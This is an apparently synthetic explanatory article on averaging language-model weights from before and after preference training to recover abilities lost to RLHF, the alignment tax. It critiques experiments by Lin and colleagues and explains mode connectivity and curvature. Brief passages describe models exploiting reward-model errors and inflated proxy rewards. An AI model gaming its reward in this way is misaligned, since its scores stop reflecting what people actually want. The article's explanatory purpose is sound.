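# Model merging to reduce the alignment tax: averaging model weights from before and after preference training

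## What is the alignment tax, and what does a reward-tax front show?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into one network, usually by some kind of averaging. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does with an input. Training a language model on human preferences leads it to give answers people like better, but may make it worse at things it could do before, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Since 2023, several groups have tried to recover the lost abilities by averaging the weights of the model after preference training with those of a model from before it. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

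### How a language model gets its training

Pretraining comes first and is the most compute-intensive stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). The network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across trillions of tokens of text. The result is the pretrained base, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example in which the pretrained GPT-3, asked what one list in some Python code was for, continued with four multiple-choice options.

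Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in InstructGPT's case, and the developers train the base model further to reproduce such answers. The result is the SFT model.

Next, the developers collect comparisons. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to score answers so that the preferred answer in a pair gets the higher score. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first answer to the second, so an answer that scores 1 point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time.

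The last stage changes the SFT model itself, using one of several methods. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is simpler still. In the version used in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model generates *n* answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, the developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers, and the cycle repeats. These methods are usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and "aligned model" will mean the output of any of them. Developers have since added a further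 stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but the original merging experiments predate its wide use.

PPO needs a brake, because a model that chases the reward model's score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. The standard brake is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's answer probabilities move away from those of its starting model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, PPO maximizes the average of

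$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, an answer of 200 tokens, each 5% more probable than under the starting model, loses about 0.2 points of reward. That is a fairly light touch, and they found that human ratings suffered both with no penalty at all and with $\beta = 2$.

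### What the early papers found

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a possible "tax" on performance that would make aligned models weaker than raw ones. They tested a mild intervention that involved no preference training. They put a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before every input, and ran the same evaluations with and without it. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though formatting changes affected scores far more. The researchers added that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

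InstructGPT's training was a heavier intervention, and it did produce an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" prompts contain solved examples, and "zero-shot" prompts contain none.

| Test | GPT-3 (pretrained base) | SFT model | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
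| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU is a similar measure for translation. PPO lowered the model's scores by about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, compared with GPT-3.

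The last column shows the earliest remedy in this literature. During PPO, the team mixed in updates on the original pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time. This brought most few-shot scores back to near GPT-3's level without lowering labelers' preference for the model's outputs, but did little for zero-shot DROP. The team also tried a stronger KL penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the usual strength, and anchored to the pretrained GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, the penalty did not fully restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. Merging is appealing largely because the simpler fix had failed by early 2022 and the one that worked needed the pretraining data, which most people outside the big developers do not have for the models they use.

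A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported nearly the opposite for large models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests after RLHF and stayed level on few-shot ones. Their small models had what the paper called "severe" alignment taxes.

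Model size alone cannot explain why the two results differ, since the InstructGPT model that got worse was more than three times larger than Anthropic's largest. The tests may explain part of the difference, though this is a guess from the published scores and neither team tested it. InstructGPT lost most on tasks where the model has to produce the answer in its own words. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the one on which its large models failed to improve, TriviaQA, requires a free-form answer. Bai and colleagues point out that they collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited the large models best. They warn against extrapolating from small models to large ones. That warning applies to the merging literature, whose first experiments all used models smaller than the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear.

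### Worse than what?

A formal definition is easy to write down. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's scores over $K$ benchmarks unrelated to the preference data, calls the average $C$, and defines the loss as

$$F = C(\text{reference model}) - C(\text{aligned model})$$

so that a positive $F$ is a tax and a negative one a bonus. It measures alignment separately, by how often the model gives the preferred answer of a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

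The measured alignment tax depends on the reference model. In the HellaSwag row above, PPO scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the SFT model. On zero-shot DROP, the tax is 14.5 points against GPT-3 but only 2.7 against the SFT model, because supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of the drop. On few-shot DROP, the tax is slightly larger against the SFT model (8.1) than against GPT-3 (7.5). The comparisons with the SFT model are approximate, because the SFT model in the table trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, whereas PPO started from a separate SFT run of two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

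The merging papers measure the tax against different reference models. Lin and colleagues use the SFT model, and *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) similarly compares its results with those of the reference model for preference training. *PAFT* (2024) compares with the pretrained bases Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which counts the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy among the things lost, also uses the pretrained base. A model halfway between an SFT model and an aligned model has all of the supervised fine-tuning and half of the preference training, while one halfway between a pretrained base and an aligned model has only half of both, including the instruction-following. Recovered benchmark points are therefore not comparable between the two settings.

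The subtraction also lets gains cancel out losses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) counted them separately by following individual items of a multilingual grammar test from the pretrained base to the finished model. Lost items outnumbered gained ones in all six model families, by 1.4 to 1 in Qwen 3.5 and 5 to 1 in Gemma 4. The losses were mostly items that the base had only narrowly got right, and they were more common in languages with little training data (25.4% of items, against 8.0% in the languages with the most). The tax therefore persists in current models, but this comparison covers post-training as a whole and doesn't show how much of the tax comes from preference training.

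### Averaging weights

Write $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ for the full list of the SFT model's weights and $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$ for the aligned model's. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones, entry by entry, gives the weight difference, which some papers call a task vector or delta parameters. The basic merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

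where $\lambda$, the mixing ratio, is the weight of the aligned model. With SFT weights of (0.50, −0.20, 1.00) and aligned weights of (0.70, −0.30, 1.00), the weight difference is (0.20, −0.10, 0), and $\lambda = 0.25$ gives (0.55, −0.225, 1.00). The operation takes a quarter of the step that preference training took. Where the "before" model is the pretrained base, the base's weights replace $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$.

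Weight averaging changes the weights after training, while the KL penalty acts on the probabilities of answers during training. Trying a new $\lambda$ requires only some arithmetic and an evaluation, but each new $\beta$ needs another training run. Ouyang and colleagues had already used a form of weight averaging in RLHF by keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during their PPO runs. This smooths over recent versions of the same model but does not pull it back towards the SFT model.

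Plain averaging treats every entry alike. TIES and DARE do not. Suppose that two fine-tuned models share a parent and that their weight differences, over four weights, are

- model 1: (0.9, −0.1, 0.6, 0.2)
- model 2: (0.5, 0.1, −0.8, −0.3)

The plain average is (0.7, 0, −0.1, −0.05). In the third position, two large changes nearly cancel. TIES first trims each list to its largest entries, say the top half, which leaves (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0, −0.8, 0). It then resolves sign conflicts. In the third position the negative change is larger, so TIES discards the 0.6 and keeps the −0.8. Averaging the remaining nonzero entries in each position gives (0.7, 0, −0.8, 0), which is added to the parent's weights, usually after scaling. With only one weight difference, there are no sign conflicts to resolve, so TIES reduces to trimming.

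DARE drops entries at random, regardless of size, and scales up the rest so that the expected total stays the same. With a drop rate of one half, the remaining entries double, so model 1's list might become (0, −0.2, 1.2, 0). This should work if fine-tuning spreads its changes redundantly over many weights, so that a random subset is enough, and if sparser lists interfere less when added together.

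SLERP, spherical linear interpolation, changes the path between two models. Halfway along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lies (0.5, 0.5), whose length has shrunk from 1 to 0.71. SLERP goes round the arc and arrives at (0.71, 0.71), length 1. In general, for vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\Omega$, it returns

$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b$$

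The effect depends on the angle. At 5 degrees, the vector at the straight line's midpoint is less than 0.1% shorter than the one at the arc's midpoint, so the choice between line and arc hardly matters for models this close together.

### Reading a reward-tax front

Among the models these recipes produce, those with higher reward usually retain less ability. The five invented models below share a starting point, A.

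| Model | Reward | Average benchmark score | Tax against A | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: SFT model | 1.0 | 60 | 0 | yes |
| B: average of A and D | 2.0 | 58 | 2 | yes |
| C: PPO, strong KL penalty | 1.5 | 57 | 3 | no, B is better on both |
| D: PPO, weak KL penalty | 3.0 | 54 | 6 | yes |
| E: PPO, medium KL penalty | 2.5 | 52 | 8 | no, D is better on both |

A model is dominated if another available model has both higher reward and better retained ability. C and E are dominated, so there is no reason to pick either if only these two scores matter. The remaining models, A, B and D, form the reward-tax front, which is a Pareto front. The choice among them depends on how much ability someone would give up for a point of reward.

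The table shows that the merged model B dominates C, but not that merging beats the KL penalty in general, because C is one run at one setting. A slightly weaker penalty, which was not tried in this example, might have given a reward of 2.0 and a score of 59, and that model would dominate B. Neither B nor E dominates the other, since E has more reward and less ability. To compare the methods, one has to run each over a range of settings, from the same starting model and with the same tests, and compare retained ability at equal reward. The two fronts may also cross, with one method ahead at modest reward and the other at high reward. Lin and colleagues did sweep the settings of the rival methods in their main comparison, but their GPT-4 evaluation compares one merged model with one unmerged model.

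Comparisons also favor merging unfairly because it is quick to tune. A team can try twenty values of $\lambda$ in the time that one PPO run takes. Benchmark scores are noisy, so the best of twenty points will look better than the best of three even if the methods are equally good. A fair comparison needs similar numbers of points for each method, or repeated runs.

The reward scores on a front may also be inflated. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half, and used one for training and the other only for scoring. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Some of the reward at the high-reward end of a front may therefore be reward-model error, and a merge that gives up that part loses less than the plot suggests. Scoring the finished models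 with a judge that wasn't used to train them removes much of the problem.

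## What happens when the weights from before and after RLHF are averaged?

The main test of plain averaging comes from Lin and colleagues, who released their paper in 2023 and published it at EMNLP in November 2024. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters that took little compute to train. Its pretraining text is public, so they could also test OpenAI's earlier remedy of mixing pretraining text into RLHF. In their main experiments, averaging the SFT model with the aligned model gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly every alternative. However, the comparison has weaknesses, and the paper's formula for the average probably swaps the two models.

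The SFT model was the base model trained for one pass over ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Preference training used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which ran for ten rounds, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers per prompt.

Three groups of tests measured the tax. The group called "common sense" has multiple-choice questions on school science (ARC), everyday physics (PIQA) and exam passages (RACE). The second group tests reading comprehension, using SQuAD and DROP, and the third tests translation from French to English.

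### How the tax grew during training

Lin and colleagues published these results as plots, so the values here are approximate. Over the ten rounds, the average reward rose from about 5 to 6.75. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 1.75 points means the higher-scoring answer should win about 85% of comparisons. Over the same rounds, reading comprehension fell from an F1 of about 17 to 11, and translation fell from about 30 BLEU to 5. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, but stayed between roughly 54% and 55%.

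During the early rise, some checkpoints beat the SFT model on both reward and accuracy, which would mean that preference training briefly had a negative tax on common sense. I would not conclude much from this, because the whole rise and fall covers about one percentage point, and a test of 6,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points at this accuracy.

The losses on the other tests are far too large to be noise. They also fit the InstructGPT and Anthropic results, where models lost most on tasks that required them to write the answer themselves. This may be partly because RLHF changes the form of the answers. F1 and BLEU both penalize surplus words, so a model that has learned to reply in a chatty, explanatory way will score worse even if its answer contains the right phrase or a decent translation. A fall from 30 BLEU to 5 makes this quite plausible, though confirming it would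 require reading the outputs. Averaging could help whether the model has lost its ability to translate or only its terse style, but recovering the style would be a smaller achievement.

### The rival methods

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with methods from several fields that had already dealt with forgetting. The table gives the settings for the main methods.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
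|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps a checkpoint from before the end of training | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Penalizes the sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| L2 penalty | Penalizes the length of the weight difference as a vector | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 |
| LoRA | Builds each layer's weight change from two small matrices, which restricts the changes it can make | Ranks 16 to 512 |
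| Distillation | Penalizes the squared gap between the model's output probabilities and the SFT model's | 0.00001, 0.001, 0.1 |
| KL penalty (PPO only) | Lowers the reward as answer probabilities move away from the starting model's | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into preference training | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times the RLHF data |

The rank in LoRA is the inner dimension of its two small matrices, so a higher rank allows more varied changes. The team needed rank 512 to get a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, but rank 16 was enough when they included the attention layers. They also tested a moving average of the weights during training, and grafting, which copies only a selected part of the weight difference into the SFT model.

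For their own method, they averaged the two models' linear layers (the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks) and varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 1.

### Averaging against the rivals

All the methods reduced the tax but gave up some reward. At equal reward, averaging kept more ability than nearly all the methods that need no pretraining data. In one plot, averaged models with rewards between about 6.6 and 7.0 score about 14 to 16.5 on reading comprehension. Without averaging, the model's score had fallen to about 11 by the time its reward reached 6.75. Averaging therefore recovered roughly half or more of the lost reading comprehension at a similar reward. On common sense, the best averaged models scored about 55.2% and the best checkpoint from the training run scored about 54.8%, a difference too small to mean much.

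Testing the KL penalty required separate PPO experiments. To make PPO a credible rival, the team tuned it over more than 20 runs and kept the best of three random seeds at the final settings. With a penalty below 0.05, training collapsed before the reward peaked, and the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. Within the workable range, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found when they raised the KL penalty for InstructGPT. However, the comparison with averaging is thin, because its plot covers only reading comprehension and has a single point for each penalty strength.

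Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. It also used far more computation, since at the highest setting the team replayed 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text alongside 400 million tokens of RLHF data.

Lin and colleagues suggest that replay fell short because it covered so little of the pretraining text. They put the share at 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, but their token counts (1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion) give 0.13%. I doubt that the small share is the main problem. A random sample has about the same mix as the full text, so material that is rare in pretraining, as French may well be, remains rare in the replay. A sample weighted towards the abilities at risk might have done much better without using more tokens. Replay had also worked well on translation in InstructGPT, where it recovered about three-quarters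 of the few-shot French-to-English score lost during PPO. I think the results show only that averaging beat uniform replay on two groups of tests for this model, and scores on one of those groups barely changed.

The preference-training method also affected how much lost ability there was to recover. With DPO, reading comprehension stayed above an F1 of about 15 and translation above about 22 BLEU, but the reward reached only about 6.5. At equal reward, rejection sampling retained more ability than DPO. Lin and colleagues call that comparison unfair because DPO does not directly optimize the reward model's score. The learning rate was also ten times higher for rejection sampling (0.00001) than for DPO (0.000001). Some of the extra forgetting under rejection sampling may come from these larger steps, which would also leave more for averaging to undo.

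### How fair was the comparison?

The methods compared with averaging were trained at a disadvantage. To combine rejection sampling with another method, Lin and colleagues first ran the ordinary loop until the reward levelled off, collecting the winning answers along the way. They then went back to the SFT model and trained it on this fixed collection with the other method added. A model with an L2 penalty, for example, learned from answers that unpenalized models had written, not from its own. Meta had used a similar shortcut for its smaller Llama 2 chat models, so this was a reasonable way to save computation. But Lin and colleagues also found that the iterative loop uses samples far more efficiently, and the aligned model used in the average came from that loop. Some of averaging's lead may be due to this difference.

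Averaging also had the advantage of being tried at more settings than distillation, which had only three, and early stopping, which had four. All the averages come from a single pair of models, so they share any chance effects of that training run. The paper shows no error bars on the fronts and does not report repeated runs for each rejection-sampling method. I trust the large gaps in reading comprehension and translation, but not the ordering of methods with similar results.

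The reward scores are another weak point. The paper describes one reward model, the team's own, which selected the training answers and apparently also scored the finished models. The high-reward end of each front may therefore be inflated, in which case the plots probably understate averaging's lead. The team later partly addressed this problem by averaging Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B, with its SFT model and scoring the results with PairRM, a public preference model that they had not trained. Averaging again gave a good front.

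The hardest limitation to get around is the small size of the models tested. The tax shrank as Bai and colleagues' models got larger, so averaging probably has more to recover in a 3-billion-parameter model than in larger ones. The Zephyr check extends the result to 7 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the models that companies deploy in 2026.

### Does a ratio of 0.2 mean mostly SFT or mostly aligned?

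Lin and colleagues call their mixing ratio α. In their formula, α is the weight of the aligned model, so it is the same as λ. They recommend α = 0.2 because they report that it consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting the reward. Taken literally, this would make the merged model 80% SFT model and 20% aligned model. It would be surprising if a model only a fifth of the way from the SFT model to the aligned model kept all of the reward.

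The plots fit the opposite reading much better. The reward rises from about 5 for the SFT model to about 7 at the top of the averaging curve. As a rough guide, suppose it rises in proportion to the aligned model's weight in the average. The table compares the rewards this implies under each reading with those in the plots.

| Range of α in the plot | Expected reward if α is the aligned model's weight | Expected reward if α is the SFT model's weight | Reward in the plot |
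|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 5.2 to 6.2 | 5.8 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 7.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 7.0 |

The Zephyr results make it unlikely that α = 0.2 literally means a merge of 20% aligned model and 80% SFT model. Zephyr's reading-comprehension scores range from about 38 to about 42 across all mixing ratios, and such a merge should have scored near 42. At α = 0.2, the merged model scored 38.9, compared with 37.5 for the unmerged aligned model. The reward results alone could still fit the literal reading if reward rises steeply and then flattens as the aligned model's share grows.

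A diagram in the paper shows a merge that takes 70% of the input layers but only 30% of the output layers from the SFT model. In the experiments that vary the ratio by layer, the team lowers α for the output layers, which matches the diagram only if α is the weight of the SFT model. The printed formulas for the L1 and L2 penalties are also unreliable. They add the penalty to a quantity that training maximizes, which would reward the model for moving away from the SFT model.

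So the recommended setting is almost certainly 80% aligned model and 20% SFT model, or λ = 0.8. Someone who follows the printed formula will get a model that has lost most of its preference training, and may conclude that averaging doesn't work. Trying both 0.2 and 0.8 takes only one extra evaluation.

Even at λ = 0.8, keeping the full reward is a better result than a proportional loss. If the merged model lost a fifth of a 2-point gain, its reward would fall by 0.4 points, enough for the reward model to prefer the unmerged model's answers about 60% of the time.

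### Later tests

Averaging does not seem to preserve reward in general. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, released in May 2024, reports that interpolating between SFT and RLHF weights reduced the tax but also lost some reward. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' claim, which concerns one favorable mixing ratio, and their own front shows reward falling as the SFT model's share grows further. The later work supports the basic trade-off, in which mixing in the SFT model recovers abilities and eventually lowers reward, but gives less reason to expect that abilities can be recovered without losing reward.

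In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) averaged preference-trained models with each other rather than with the SFT model they came from, so the study does not replicate the before-and-after average. They used a larger model, PLLuM-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model for Polish. They trained copies of its SFT version on more than 20,000 human-annotated preference pairs, using three methods: DPO; KTO, which can learn from unpaired answers; and ORPO, which combines a preference objective with supervised fine-tuning. The SFT model served only as the point from which they measured weight differences for SLERP. They did not test whether the merges recovered abilities that preference training had damaged.

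For each of 181 prompts, Llama-3.1-70B compared the merged model's answer with a human-written one on seven criteria, including safety, factuality and proactivity. A model's score is the share of prompts on which its answer was at least as good, averaged over three runs.

| Pair, merged half and half | Linear average against the mean of its parents (points) | SLERP against the mean of its parents (points) |
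|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | −5.7 | +1.4 |
| DPO and KTO | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| ORPO and KTO | +0.1 | +1.6 |

These figures are averages over the seven criteria, in percentage points. The losses came mainly from proactivity, where linear averaging lowered the ORPO–DPO merge's score by 20 points and the DPO–KTO merge's by 22. Safety changed by at most 1.5 points in any merge. With 181 prompts, a single model's score on one criterion has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, so most of the smaller differences could be noise.

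The study bears indirectly on before-and-after averaging, because a linear average of two aligned models may also be a partial return to the SFT model. If the two models' weight differences from the SFT model are equally long and at right angles, their linear midpoint is only 0.71 times as far from the SFT model as either aligned model. SLERP avoids this shrinkage. The partial return could explain why the linear average lost proactivity and why SLERP turned the ORPO–DPO merge's loss into a 4-point gain.

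The DPO–KTO pair fits this explanation less well. Motyka and colleagues found that those two methods changed the weights in the most similar directions, so linear averaging should have shortened the step least. Yet that merge lost the most proactivity, and SLERP recovered only about half of the loss. SLERP also produced models that did not work at all until the team linearly averaged the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. One could test the explanation directly by averaging each aligned model with the SFT model at λ = 0.71 and checking whether proactivity falls by a similar amount.

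## Why can an average do better than the straight line between two models?

With an SFT model and an aligned model, one can trade reward for ability without merging by sending each prompt to one of the two at random. If the aligned model gets 40% of the prompts, expected reward and expected accuracy each lie 40% of the way from the SFT model's value to the aligned model's. Varying the percentage traces the straight line between the two models on a reward-tax plot. Merging removes the need to keep two models, but its only other benefit comes when the average lands above this line. Lin and colleagues' averages landed several points above it on reading comprehension. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that does not work at all.

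### Which networks survive averaging?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, but showed each copy the images in a different random order. They then measured the error rate $E$ at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of final weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of its two ends:

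$$\max_{\lambda} E\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(\theta_1) + E(\theta_2)\big)$$

If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to 2 percentage points), the two networks are linearly mode connected.

Copies that separated at the very start of training were not connected. In all but the smallest network, the error along the line rose to that of random guessing. Copies that separated slightly later were connected. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small network, and the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, but that does not explain the difference, because the result was the same on two of the networks when every copy got a full-length training run after the separation.

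A shared starting point probably helps because the neurons in a network have no fixed order. Two networks trained separately can learn the same feature but store it in different neurons, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Early training determines which neuron does what, so models that share it are likely to store the same features in the same neurons.

Fine-tuned models share all of pretraining, so they should be easier to average. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) confirmed this for image models. It found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also much closer together. On clip-art images, the distance between two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with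 822 for two models trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues say the fine-tuned models lie in one basin, a region of low loss, and suggest that points between them may be nearer its center and generalize better.

Both studies compared two models trained for the same task. An SFT model and an aligned model are meant to differ, so the definition of a barrier doesn't fit them well. If one model has an error rate of 10% and the other 30%, the highest error on the path is at least 30%, so the barrier is at least 10 points even if the error changes at a constant rate along the way. For such a pair, it is more sensible to compare scores along the path with the straight line between the two models' scores.

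Sharing a starting point also doesn't guarantee a low-loss path between two models. *MERGETUNE* (2026) reports high loss barriers between vision-language models and their own fine-tuned versions, and proposes a further round of training to find weights with a low-loss path to both.

### Averages that beat both parents

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest early case of averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The model was CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web and can classify a picture by matching it to a short description of each class. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on four of five altered versions of the test, including one made of sketches. This resembles an alignment tax, with ImageNet accuracy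 in place of reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its third row is the mean of the first two.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Random choice between the two for each image | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Average of the weights, λ = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The merged model scored more than 5 points above the straight line on both measures and beat the two models it was made from on both. Wortsman and colleagues also tried stopping fine-tuning at various points, using other learning rates and penalizing weight changes, but none of these matched the curve of averaged models. The only other method that matched it was a moving average of the weights during training.

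An experiment that fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer explains part of the effect. That layer is linear, so averaging its weights gives the same predictions as averaging the two models' scores for each class. In this experiment, the average was about 3 points above the line on both measures. The average does better because each model tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles well. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the original model scores "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 1, while the fine-tuned model scores them 2 and 3. The average scores are 3.5 and 2, so the merged model gets it right. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model is usually more confident, so the merged model gives its answer. A random choice between the two models would be wrong on half of the images where only one of them is right.

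Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and later results with other models are mixed. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which fine-tuned a text classifier, the model halfway between the released and fine-tuned weights scored 6.9 points above the straight line, though about 3 points below the fine-tuned model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used preference training to turn a general vision-language model into a reward model for generated images. Merging the two models put visual understanding below the straight line, especially at small λ, and no merge had better preference accuracy than the unmerged reward model. Averaging weights from before and after preference training can therefore be worse than choosing randomly between the two models.

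### How much does curvature explain?

An invented example with a single weight shows the simplest way an average can do better than the line. Let the weight equal λ, with the SFT model at 0 and the aligned model at 1. Suppose the capability loss is λ² and the reward loss is (1 − λ)². The SFT model then has a capability loss of 0 and a reward loss of 1, and the aligned model has the reverse. Choosing between the two models at random with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each measure. The averaged model, at λ = 0.5, has a loss of only 0.25 on each.

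Each loss is flat near its own minimum, so a small move away from it raises the loss very little. At λ = 0.8, the merged model loses 4% of the reward gain but recovers 36% of the lost capability. Randomly sending 80% of prompts to the aligned model and the rest to the SFT model would lose 20% and recover 20%. This may be why Lin and colleagues could give the SFT model a weight of 0.2 without a visible loss of reward.

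In general, if the loss curves upwards at a constant rate $H$ along the line between two models a distance $d$ apart, the loss at the midpoint is $Hd^2/8$ below the straight line between the losses at the two ends. In the example, $H = 2$ and $d = 1$, which gives 0.25. If the loss curves downwards at the same rate, the midpoint is worse than the straight line by the same amount. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a bound on the damage from merging that gets tighter as the two models get closer. By the formula above, models that are very close together also have little to gain.

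The same arithmetic applies with billions of weights. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to explain why averaging checkpoints from a single pretraining run helps. Each checkpoint's weights differ from the best weights by some error, and if the errors point in different directions, averaging cancels part of them. *Rewarded soups* (2023) speculates that a similar reduction in variance may explain why averaging models trained on different rewards sometimes beats training one model on a mixture of those rewards.

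But curvature alone cannot explain why averaging beat early stopping. In a model with one weight, training that moves steadily from 0 to 1 passes through 0.5, so stopping there gives the same model as averaging the two endpoints.

With more weights, training can take an indirect path, and then stopping early and averaging give different results. Suppose preference training moves two weights from 0 to 1, finishing with the first before it starts on the second, and each weight accounts for half of the reward loss. Stopping halfway leaves the weights at (1, 0), with a reward loss of 0.5, whereas averaging the start and the end gives (0.5, 0.5), with a reward loss of 0.25. If capability depends only on the first weight, the stopped model has a capability loss of 1 and the average only 0.25, so the average is better on both measures. If capability depends only on the second weight, the stopped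 model has lost no capability, while any average with the same reward has lost some.

On this account, averaging does better than early stopping when the earliest changes in training damage abilities most. Lin and colleagues plot the scores during training but not how the weights changed, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

### The feature-diversity argument

Lin and colleagues give a different explanation. Two models trained differently may rely on different clues, and a merged model that uses both sets should fail less often. They extended the mathematics in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), which deals with one task under changing conditions, to cover two tasks.

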